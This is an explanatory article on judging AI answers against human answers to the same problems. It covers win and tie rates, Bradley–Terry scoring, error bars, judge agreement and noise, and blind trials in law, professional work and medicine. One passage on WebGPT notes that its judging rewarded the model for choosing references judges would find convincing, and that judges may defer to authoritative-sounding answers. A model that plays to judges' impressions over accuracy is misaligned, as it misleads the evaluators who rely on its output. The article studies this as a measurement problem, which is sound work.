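# Judging AI answers side by side with human answers to the same problem

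## What a side-by-side comparison with human answers is

In a side-by-side comparison, a person and an AI system answer the same problem, and a judge reads the two answers next to each other and picks the better one. Researchers have used the method on summaries of web posts, answers to law students, medical advice and ordinary office work. The public usually hears a single percentage, which means little without some knowledge of how the comparison was set up.

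In one trial, a professor of contract law submits the sort of question students ask after class. Someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim race to Alcatraz Island. When the swimmers are about halfway there, he shouts through a bullhorn from Fisherman's Wharf that he revokes the offer. Can the winner insist on the prize? A colleague types an answer, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on it and to look nothing up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, also answers, under instructions to write like a law professor in office hours and to aim for about 90 words. Then a professor who wrote neither answer reads both without names attached and chooses which one to give to a student.

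In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) ran trials like this with sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools, who made 2,918 choices over forty questions. When choosing between an AI answer and a professor's answer, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time.

The professor who chooses is the *judge*, or an *automated judge* if an AI system does the choosing. The colleague's text is the *human answer*, the standard of comparison. A *paired comparison* is one choice between two answers to the same problem, and the *win rate* is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers the AI answer. Some designs let the judge declare a tie, and the *win-or-tie rate* counts ties along with wins. People claim *parity*, meaning that AI answers are as good as human ones, when either rate is near 50%. Both rates measure only how the AI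 answers compare with the human ones, so a rate near 50% is possible whether both sets of answers are poor or superb.

*Blinding* means hiding from the judge which answer came from the AI. Some experiments instead attach a *source label* to an answer, a statement that a person or an AI wrote it, which may be true or false.

The remaining terms concern how far to trust the verdicts. *Agreement* is how often two professors who see the same pair choose the same answer, and *chance-corrected agreement* subtracts the matches that guessing would produce. *Reliability* is whether sixteen other professors, or forty other questions, would give the same result. *Validity*, which is harder to establish, is whether the choice tracks what it stands in for, such as correctness or usefulness. Salinas and colleagues treat their result as evidence about the quality of short answers, and they say explicitly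 that it does not prove students learn more.

### The designer's choices

The win rate is relative to the human answer, so it depends heavily on who wrote that answer and how hard they tried. The law professors wrote quickly, as they would with a queue of students waiting. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering with two kinds of human answer. Some were written by paid contractors, who used the same search tool and took about fifteen minutes per answer. Others were the highest-voted replies on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the question was why we decided that certain words are "bad", the contractor wrote more than two hundred words, with references, on obscenity law and the history of particular slurs, while the top Reddit reply recommended a podcast. Beating the Reddit reply is much easier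 than beating the contractor's answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used professional work that took much longer, about seven hours on average, and its judges spent over an hour on each comparison.

Studies also differ in their choice of judge. Law professors already know the doctrine and apply their own standards. The WebGPT contractors mostly had a degree but no special expertise in the question, so the researchers gave them a long written procedure. It told them to read each answer, rate how trustworthy its references were, mark how well the references supported each claim, and only then give an overall verdict. Each comparison took them about ten minutes, while a professor in test runs of the law study needed about 45 seconds. An expert can recognise a misstated rule in that time but can't look up a case.

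Judges can recognise an AI answer by its style, so blinding takes more than removing names. Salinas and colleagues standardised the typography and randomised which answer appeared on the left. They kept chatbot-like openers, such as praise for the question, because many of the professors had written them too. Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from their model's answers before comparing them with Reddit replies, which rarely have any. They still thought the difference in style made this comparison less blind than their comparison with the contractors' answers.

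Comparisons also differ in how they handle ties. The law professors had to choose an answer even when they had no preference. The organisers reasoned that a forced choice gets more information from each vote, and that if two answers really are equal, the votes will split at random and the total will show it. Nakano and colleagues let judges call two answers equally good and counted each tie as half a win. The same set of opinions can produce a score above or below 50% depending on which rule is used.

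The wording of the question also matters. "Which is better?" leaves the judge to decide what better means. The law professors had to say which response they would rather give to a student in office hours, a question that rewards clarity and brevity as well as accuracy. For the Reddit comparison, the WebGPT judges said which answer would be more helpful to the person who asked. For the comparison with contractors, the instructions ranked the criteria, with unsupported claims first. A charming answer with one unsupported claim might win under the Reddit wording but lose under the contractor wording. A study's designer could also ask whether a client would accept the work, which sets a threshold instead of asking for a ranking, so both answers might pass, or neither.

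### Methods that look similar

Judges can compare two AI systems in much the same way. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site, vote between two anonymous chatbots, and the law study modelled its voting page on that site. Some pairs in the law study set Gemini against NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the course textbook, and NotebookLM won only about 40% of them. Such results help people choose between products, but only pairs that include a human answer can show whether either system is as good as a professor.

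Comparing answers side by side also differs from the task usually associated with the Turing test, in which the judge tries to guess which text is the machine's and uses quality only as a clue. A judge could spot the AI answer every time and prefer it every time, or fail to tell the two apart and still find one clearly better. A blind paired comparison is flawed if the judge can guess which answer came from the AI.

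Marking against an answer key needs only a record of what is correct, not a human answer. Nakano and colleagues also did this with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short fixed answers. A model that read WebGPT's output matched the correct answer exactly 69.5% of the time, against 58.7% for a similar model without it. They also had people assess whether WebGPT's answers were true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to tempt people into common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was below human performance. The same model won more than half of its paired comparisons with the contractors, on a different set of questions, but that did not mean it was more truthful than people in general.

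### Why use it where no answer key exists

The usual argument for paired comparison is that many problems have no single correct answer. "Two opposing arguments can both be good," Sarath Sanga, a co-author of the law study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. A grader using an answer key that listed only one of the two arguments would fail a student or a model for making the other.

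This only partly fits the law study. The professors who submitted the forty questions labelled 24 of them, including the swim race, as having one clear answer or a narrow range of compatible ones. Graders could therefore have used an answer key to check the conclusions of many answers, but not the explanations. There are many correct ways to tell a first-year student why the winner can or cannot collect, and they differ in what they put first, what they leave out and how easy they are to follow. An expert comparing two answers can weigh all of these differences at once without writing down the criteria.

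A cheaper alternative is to have a program measure how closely a machine's text resembles one written by a person. For years, researchers on automatic summarisation relied on ROUGE, which scores a machine summary by the wording it shares with a human one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) checked ROUGE against the choices of human judges. When both summaries came from models trained only to imitate human summaries, the judges preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from the study's better models, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Resemblance to a human text stops being informative once the machine's text is about as good as the human's, which is when people most want to know which is better.

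### Two early studies

That 2020 study, also from OpenAI, is an early example of the full design applied to a language model. It used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, which served as the human answers. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for advice before a first date at the beach. His own summary mentions the beach, three years in a relationship and being terrified. In the model's summary, he is cycling to the beach on his first ever date, feels nervous and excited, and wants tips. Neither summary is bad, and two judges could easily disagree about which is better. In the study's main evaluations, two judges of the same pair agreed 73% of the time.

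The researchers first collected judges' choices between pairs of summaries. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then trained the summarising model to score well with the reward model. A summarising model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the human summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries beat them in 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter version trained on judges' choices beat them in about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries, which lowered the figure by about five points.

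WebGPT followed in 2021. Judges preferred its answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the top Reddit replies 69% of the time. The best earlier system that Nakano and colleagues cite had won 23% of the time against the Reddit replies. They put more weight on the 56% because the contractors' answers included references that judges could check and reflected more consistent effort. However, WebGPT produced 64 candidate answers to each question, and a reward model chose the one it predicted judges would like best, while the contractor got one attempt. This was a fair test of the system as built, but a typical WebGPT draft would have done worse.

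All of these numbers come from models in the GPT-3 family, which later systems surpassed long ago, so 56% and 61% are no longer a guide to how AI answers compare with human ones. The side-by-side design is still in use.

### Better, liked more, or given way to

In the swim race example, the judge might pick the AI answer for different reasons, and her vote would look the same in each case. She may pick it because it is better, in that it gets the rule right and explains it well (quality). She may simply like its length or manner more (preference). Or she may only half remember the rule and let the AI answer stand because it sounds confident (*deference*). Deference means accepting the machine's answer without checking it, either because it is the machine's or because it sounds authoritative.

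Even experts can prefer an answer that isn't better. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, had physicians rate answers to 100 real patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The physicians rated each answer separately, so these were not paired comparisons. The doctors' answers averaged 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated as a whole, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. GPT-4's averages differed much less, at 0.92 and 0.98. The doctors had written shorter and plainer answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length and polish for correctness. That is plausible but not certain, because an answer can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true, and raters would be right to mark the whole answer down.

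Length causes the same difficulty in paired comparisons. Longer answers won more often in the law study, and some of that may be reasonable, since a longer answer can include more of what a student needs.

Blinding stops judges from favouring an answer because it came from an AI, provided they cannot tell which answer is the AI's. But a blinded judge who lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim may still rely on fluency, a firm tone or citations. Nakano and colleagues worried about this in their own system, whose answers "appear more authoritative" partly because they cite sources. For the Reddit comparison, they removed the model's citations and told judges to look up any claim that was not obvious to them. In the comparison with contractors, judges checked whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but did not have to research whether it was true. The researchers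 acknowledged that this rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing.

The law study offers some reassurance, because Salinas and colleagues scored each answer for confident wording and found no significant link between that score and winning. But their judges were specialists assessing answers in their own field, and a score based on wording cannot detect a wrong rule stated in a plain, even tone.

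Deference is not always a mistake. Siding with an AI answer that is right is *warranted reliance*, whether or not the judge checked it. This would describe the judge who let the swim-race rule stand, if the AI answer has that rule right. A paired comparison does not establish which answer is right, so a researcher needs an independent way to determine that before measuring how often reliance is warranted.

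## From individual choices to a score: win rates, agreement and noise

A study that collects thousands of verdicts usually reports them as one percentage. The calculation is short, but it involves choices that can move the result by ten or twenty points or make a clear lead look like a close contest.

### Counting wins and ties

The win rate counts only the AI's wins. The win-or-tie rate also counts ties, so it is higher by exactly the share of comparisons that end in a tie.

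OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports both a win-or-tie rate and a clear-win rate for GDPval, the benchmark in which professionals compare a model's work with a fellow professional's. GPT‑5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI led with this number when it announced its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The model clearly won 49.8% of comparisons, according to an appendix, so 21.1% were ties and the human work won the other 29.1%. The human work therefore won or tied 50.2% of comparisons, which means that both sides had a win-or-tie rate above 50%.

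Ties therefore shift the mark for parity away from 50%. If a share t of comparisons are ties and the two sides are evenly matched, each side has a win rate of 50% − t/2 and a win-or-tie rate of 50% + t/2. With 21.1% ties, those marks are 39.4% and 60.6%. GPT‑5.2 Thinking's win rate of 49.8% and win-or-tie rate of 70.9% are each about ten points higher, so it did lead the professionals. Measuring from 50% would overstate that lead with the win-or-tie rate and hide it with the win rate.

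There are two common ways to fold ties into one number. *WebGPT* counted each tie as half a win, and so did *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which compared simulated judges' questions with the ones real justices had asked. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) left ties out, divided wins by wins plus losses, and reported the share of ties separately. Both rules can be applied to OpenAI's figures:

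| GDPval result | GPT‑5 | GPT‑5.2 Thinking | GPT‑5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties (the difference) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Ties as half a win | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Ties left out | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" figure | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

OpenAI does not explain its "no ties" figure, but in every column it is within a point of the result from counting each tie as half a win. We would expect this if judges who saw no difference had to choose anyway and split about evenly, as the organisers of the law study assumed they would.

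The choice of rate also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.2 Thinking, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points and the win rate by 14. More than half of the rise in the win-or-tie rate therefore came from additional ties.

A figure labelled as a win rate may include ties. In their cost estimates, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often judges rate the model's work better than the human's, and they list 39.0% for GPT‑5. That is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later published as wins or ties, and well above the 35.5% it published as clear wins. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, offers both rates and shows the win rate by default. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists 84.9% as wins or ties for a later model. That means the model lost 15.1% of comparisons, but readers can't tell from this figure how the rest divides between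 wins and ties.

A bad response can still win against a worse one, so *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* also reports a "bad rate", the share of comparisons in which the judge thought both responses were bad.

### Scoring many competitors at once

The number of possible pairings grows quickly as AI systems are added. Ten systems plus a set of human answers make 55 pairings. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators compare translations side by side. They found it impractical to cover every pairing, so they chose five for each language pair.

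The Bradley–Terry model fills in the missing pairings. It gives each competitor i a positive strength s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose the human answers have strength 1 and system A beats them in 75% of comparisons. A's strength must then be 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. No judge compares system B with a human answer, but B wins 40% of its comparisons with A. B's strength must then be 2, because 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The model predicts that B would beat the human answers in 67% of comparisons, because 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. Real results rarely fit the model exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the whole set of observed choices most probable.

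Only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling every strength changes no prediction. A chain of comparisons therefore has to connect all the competitors, including human answers if we want to learn anything about people from the ranking. Elo ratings, known from chess, put the same model on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. System A's three-to-one odds correspond to a gap of about 190 points. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) ranked AI systems that make teaching videos by Elo ratings computed from crowd workers' blind choices, and sent only the top systems to a panel of ten teachers, principals and professors.

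The model's weakness is that it gives each competitor a single number. B's 67% comes partly from comparisons between two AI texts, where judges may care about different things than when they compare an AI text with a human one. If A beats the human answers by being thorough and B sometimes beats A by being brief, B could still lose to the human answers. Comparing B with the human answers directly gives better evidence, when a study can do it. The model adds nothing to a study with only one AI system and one set of human answers, because the ratio of strengths is then the ratio of wins to losses.

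### Verdicts that are not independent

The usual error bar on a win rate is calculated as if the verdicts were independent. With a win rate p and n verdicts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Under GDPval's design, each model attempts each of 220 tasks three times and three judges assess each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. For a win rate near 50%, the formula gives a margin of ±2.2 percentage points.

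But the nine verdicts on one task share a problem and a human answer. If the professional did that task poorly, the AI will probably win most of the nine. In the extreme case where all nine always match, the study has only 220 independent results, and the margin is ±6.6 points. For groups of equal size m, a standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts in the same group. If ρ were 0.3, the margin would be ±4.1 points.

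Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general correction. For each pair of scores in the same group, it multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. Miller tried it on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34 points with the correction and 0.44 without it. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, it was 1.62 with the correction and 0.86 without. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction made little difference (0.51 against 0.46). These are ordinary tests with groups of related questions, but the same reasoning applies to verdicts that share an author or a judge.

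Differences between judges matter especially because studies have few judges and each gives many verdicts. With sixteen judges giving 180 verdicts each, roughly the shape of the law study, the simple formula gives a margin of ±1.8 points near a win rate of 50%. If two verdicts from the same judge correlate at only 0.05, perhaps because some judges like bullet points and others don't, the margin grows to ±5.8 points.

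Whether to make that correction depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on the study's design, meaning how the researchers drew their sample or assigned the treatments. Researchers can treat these sixteen judges as fixed if they want to describe only them, but if they want to generalise to law professors, they have a sample of sixteen people, however many verdicts each judge gave.

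Collecting more verdicts on the same problems makes a score less noisy only up to a point. Miller splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation within each question. In a worked example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, getting two answers to each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and getting four cuts it by half. More answers to the same questions can never cut it by more than two thirds in this example, and only adding questions reduces the rest.

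Researchers also use the bootstrap, in which they redraw their data at random many times, with replacement, and see how much the result changes. Their choice of what to redraw determines which sources of chance variation the error bar includes. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared AI tools blind, and the researchers redrew whole questions. For their agreement figures, Patwardhan and colleagues redrew the grades within each piece of work. Their error bars therefore show how much agreement might vary with a different sample of grades, but not with a different set of tasks.

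### Agreement and chance

GDPval's measure of agreement codes each verdict as 1 if the judge prefers the AI's work, 0 if the judge prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two randomly chosen verdicts H1 and H2 on the same work,

A = E[1 − |H1 − H2|]

where E means the average. Matching verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. Patwardhan and colleagues found an average of 70.8%.

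This is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who guessed would also agree fairly often. Two judges who tossed coins would score 50%. If they instead picked at random among win, tie and loss, there would be nine equally likely combinations. Three match and score 1, four pair a tie with a win or a loss and score 0.5, and two pair a win with a loss and score 0, so the average is 5/9, or about 56%.

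Chance-corrected agreement, (A − chance)/(1 − chance), is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The professionals' 70.8% becomes 0.42 against the two-way baseline and 0.34 against the three-way one. Patwardhan and colleagues considered standard chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa less suitable because their verdicts have an order, with a tie between a win and a loss. But weighted versions of kappa account for order by giving partial credit for near misses, so the ordering is no reason to skip the correction for chance.

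Neither baseline accounts for lopsided results. GPT‑4o, an older model, scored 12.5% on GDPval. Two judges who ignored the work and each voted for the model at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weakest models, and they attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is probably true, but raw agreement also tends to rise when one side nearly always wins.

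Ties also lower agreement, because two judges who see the same small difference may disagree about whether it is enough to pick a winner. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an automated judge with three native speakers, of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 samples per language. Cohen's kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the automated judge nor the native speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. The paper's conclusion that they disagree only about whether to call a tie is slightly too strong, since they still picked opposite winners in 7 to 12% of those comparisons. Leaving out ties also removes many of the hardest pairs, so judges forced to choose a winner for every pair would probably agree less often than 88 to 93% of the time.

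### What noise does to a win rate

Disagreement between judges changes the score. Suppose every pair has a true winner and each judge independently picks the wrong answer 18% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time, almost exactly the agreement rate in GDPval.

In this model, the AI gets a vote when it is truly better and the judge is right, or when it is truly worse and the judge is wrong. If it is truly better in a share t of pairs, the observed win rate is

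p = 0.82t + 0.18(1 − t) = 0.18 + 0.64t

An observed win rate of 40% therefore corresponds to a true rate of (0.40 − 0.18)/0.64, or 34%. The distortion grows as the true rate moves away from 50%. An AI that is truly better in 20% of pairs appears to win 31%, one that is never better appears to win 18%, and one that is always better appears to win only 82%. Noise pulls every score toward 50%, and judges who guessed every time would produce a win rate of about 50% whatever answers they saw.

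Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this. With a million single verdicts, the error bar would be tiny but still centered on 40%, which is the wrong number. Taking a majority vote on each pair helps. If three judges each have an 18% error rate, their majority is wrong about 9% of the time, and the observed rate falls from 40% to 37%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a more general version of the equation, in which judges may err more often in one direction than the other, and notes that it holds for win rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1970s method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Both papers are about automated judges, whose error rates researchers can measure on a sample with known answers. With human experts and no answer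 key, researchers can only infer the error rate from how often the experts disagree.

GDPval offers a partial check on the model's predictions. If the observed win rate is 40%, the predicted chance that a second judge reverses an AI loss is 0.18 × 0.82/0.60, or about 25%. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine work by GPT‑5 that had lost, and 23% of their ratings favored GPT‑5's work. With GPT‑5's own "no ties" score of 37.1% in place of 40%, the predicted chance is 23.5%.

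The match is close, but a fresh blind comparison might have produced more reversals. The second experts were grading how serious each failure was, from "acceptable but subpar" to "catastrophic", and to reverse the verdict they had to choose the option of disagreeing with the original judge.

The 23% also doesn't mean that GPT‑5 deserved a higher score, because re-examining only the losses misses the wins that a second judge would reverse. Under the same assumptions, when the AI's win rate is 40%, a second judge would reverse about 37% of its wins. The same number of verdicts would flip in each direction, but there are fewer wins, so a larger share of them would flip.

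One of the calculation's strong assumptions is that judges err equally often on every pair, but GDPval's results contradict it. If judges erred 18% of the time on every pair, no model could score below 18%, yet GPT‑4o scored 12.5%. Judges must make fewer mistakes when the AI's work is clearly worse, so they probably make more when the two answers are close in quality. A correction based on average agreement would then be too small for the strongest models.

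The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side. If most judges overrate long answers, they will make the same mistakes. Their agreement will rise, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

The most important assumption is that every pair has a true winner. If judges instead always agreed on 42% of pairs and the other 58% were toss-ups, agreement would still be 71%. An observed win rate of 40% would then mean that the AI answer is clearly better in 11% of pairs, the human answer is clearly better in 31%, and neither is better in the other 58%. If every pair has a true winner, the same figures mean that the human answer is better in two thirds of pairs.

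The agreement rate alone can't show whether the judges are noisy or many pairs of answers are toss-ups. Having three judges per pair helps little, because how often two of them agree determines how often all three do. Ten judges per pair can distinguish the two explanations. If the judges are noisy, they should split about eight to two on most pairs, whereas if many pairs are toss-ups, a large group of verdicts should be unanimous and another group should split near five to five.

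### Comparing people with people

Calling an AI "as good as a professional" suggests that its work falls within the range of what professionals produce. To measure that range, researchers need a human-against-human control, in which judges also compare two human answers to the same problem without knowing that both are human.

If researchers draw two people at random from the same pool and call one the challenger, the challenger will on average win as often as it loses. Researchers can know this without running a human-versus-human control, but the control measures how often judges call two human answers a tie, which determines how often a human challenger would win or tie. If that tie rate matched the 21.1% in GPT‑5.2 Thinking's results, a human challenger would win or tie 60.6% of the time, and that would be the figure to compare with the model's 70.9%. The control also shows how well judges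 agree when no AI is involved. If their agreement on pairs of human answers is barely above chance, a score near 50% for an AI may reflect the judges more than the AI.

Professionals differ in skill, so an AI can win half its comparisons against a group of them and still be worse than the best. Say three professionals have Bradley–Terry strengths of 1, 2 and 4. An AI with strength 2 beats the weakest 67% of the time, the middle one 50% and the strongest 33%, which averages 50%. The strongest professional beats the other two 67% and 80% of the time. Parity with this group means being as good as its middle member, so a client who can hire the strongest should still do so.

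*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares the top-rated human reviewer, the lowest-rated human reviewer and three AI reviewers of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Scientists rated the reviews separately instead of choosing between two, but the result still depended on which human was compared with the AI. The difference in correctness between human and AI reviewers was smaller when the human was the lowest-rated one, and in that case it was not statistically significant for any of the three AI systems. A study that included only the lowest-rated human could have found no clear difference in correctness between human and AI reviewers.

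### What raises or lowers agreement among experts

Agreement depends heavily on what judges assess. Bologna and colleagues had three physicians rate each clinical answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that judges who guess would use every category equally often. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks was only 0.24 for whole answers and either 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

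Their explanation is sensible. A physician can check one factual sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. To notice a missing warning, the physician has to think of what the answer should have contained, and different physicians will think of different things.

Some of the rise in agreement on correctness may come from the statistic, though. Average correctness scores for sentences were between 0.93 and 0.99, so the physicians approved of nearly everything. Judges who approved 97% of sentences at random would reach a Randolph's kappa of about 0.91 on a three-point scale.

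Rating sentences took almost twice as long (460 seconds per answer against 239), but rating three sentences instead of six gave very similar results. The physicians felt about equally confident either way, so their confidence did not indicate how well they agreed. Bologna and colleagues note that of 14 earlier studies with expert ratings of clinical answers, only four reported how well the experts agreed.

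These were all ratings of single answers. The case for paired comparison assumes that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they score each alone, an idea that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. Song and colleagues tested this by having the same three translators assess each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

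Asking translators to choose the better of two translations barely improved agreement. Compared with marking errors in one translation at a time, alpha rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors in both translations side by side raised it further, to 0.251 and 0.359. When two translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 67% of the time if they saw both together, against 27% if they saw them separately, for Chinese to English. Much of the benefit seems to come from looking for specific errors with both texts in view. Song and colleagues suggest that simply choosing the better translation is harder because the translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, but it costs about a third less.

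All of those alphas are low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), by contrast, many of the pairs set a very good caption against a very bad one. Eight people chose which caption fitted the image better, and they agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. An agreement figure therefore means little without knowing how close in quality the paired items were, because two studies with equally careful judges can report very different numbers.

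Results are mixed on whether automated judges agree more when they compare answers directly than when they score each one separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language models agreed on the better piece of advice 88% of the time when they compared candidates directly with a human reference, and 75% when they scored each one separately. Direct comparison also matched the majority of human rankings more often (73% against 63 to 69%). *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted models' separate scores into choices between the same pairs of replies and found no significant difference in agreement. Direct comparison may make judges more consistent, but the gain is sometimes too small to detect, so a study that relies on it should measure it.

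## Blind trials in medicine, law and peer review

Doctors, law professors and former journal editors have compared AI answers with answers from their own profession without knowing which was which, and usually preferred the AI's. But the human answers in these trials range from unpaid replies on Reddit to reviews by well-paid experts, so similar win rates can mean different things.

### Patients' questions on Reddit

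For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer health questions. They used only replies from physicians, which they expected to be the best, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, then a new product. They deleted anything that revealed which response was ChatGPT's, such as a remark that it was an AI, and shuffled the order. Three health professionals then read each pair, chose the better response and rated both for quality and empathy.

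The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's response in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, according to figures the blog Healthcare Economist quotes from the paper. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's responses as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's responses as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The published margin of error is a little over three points. Three people read each pair, so the evaluations were not fully independent, but counting each of the 195 pairs only once would still give a margin of only six points. ChatGPT's lead was far too large to be explained by sampling error.

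The physicians' answers are the weak point of the comparison. Hedrih (2024), in *ChatGPT gives better answers to health-related questions than human physicians, study finds*, notes that the physicians were volunteers on a free forum, that their effort is unknown, and that full effort would probably have changed the result. The evaluators rated 27% of the physicians' answers as less than acceptable, against 3% of ChatGPT's, so in roughly a quarter of cases ChatGPT only had to beat an answer that the evaluator thought inadequate. A doctor writing to her own patient would know the patient's history and be responsible for the advice.

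Other raters have been just as critical of such replies. Assessors in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) scored answers to health questions from Reddit in ten areas, including empathy and the use of references. In nine of the ten areas, they gave replies tagged as coming from physicians negative ratings at least 45% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers received positive ratings more than 90% of the time in nine areas. The assessors rated each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so the results show that the Reddit replies were poor by the assessors' standards, not merely worse than a chatbot's.

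*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's responses higher for quality and empathy. The original result therefore did not depend on a few unusual evaluators, although the new study used the same weak human answers. The researchers also coded the content of the responses. The chatbot's had more validation and more praise for seeking help, but also more biomedical information, and they seemed less hurried. Patients can reasonably value all of that, but the hurry of volunteers on a forum is little evidence of how well physicians can explain things.

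In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT at answering real questions about drug treatment, although their median answer was only 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186. Longer answers evidently don't always win. The trial was meant to be blind, but when asked which responses came from an AI, a beginner recognised 69 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, and two more experienced evaluators recognised all 70. Their verdicts may still be right, but hiding the names did nothing to prevent a bias for or against AI. Ayers and colleagues' evaluators could also have recognised the AI's answers, because deleting an explicit "I am an AI" doesn't change an answer's length or manner.

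### Two newer medical surveys

Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, returned to r/AskDocs with newer models and an international group of judges. They chose recent, highly rated physician replies, which should be harder to beat than randomly selected ones, and pasted each patient's question unedited into GPT-4 and Meta AI. Fifty-two physicians each saw three questions and ranked the three answers to each by appropriateness.

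GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons, or 79%. The paper doesn't give the equivalent figure for Meta AI, but it can be calculated from the average ranks. An answer's rank is one plus the number of answers placed above it. The physicians' answers had an average rank of 2.53, so an average of 1.53 AI answers ranked above them. GPT-4 accounts for 0.79 of that, which leaves 0.74 for Meta AI. Meta AI's answer therefore ranked above the physician's in about 74% of comparisons.

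Two years of progress may have made a difference even though GPT-4 and the early ChatGPT both scored 79%. The physicians' replies were chosen differently in the two comparisons, and the judges were different people. Judges' errors also narrow the gap between high win rates, so they could easily hide a real improvement.

Brooks and colleagues' sample is far too small to support the point they emphasise, that the preference held across continents and levels of experience. It had 25 physicians from North America and 13 from Africa, but only one from Europe, so the finding that Europe slightly favoured Meta AI over GPT-4 rests on one person's rankings of three sets of answers. Meta AI's average European rank is also uncertain, because the abstract gives it as 1.33 and the results section as 1.67. The paper also describes selecting 20 questions and then showing physicians questions from a bank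 of 30. Neither inconsistency threatens the overall preference, which is large, but the regional comparisons are much less secure, and the paper's subtitle calls the survey preliminary.

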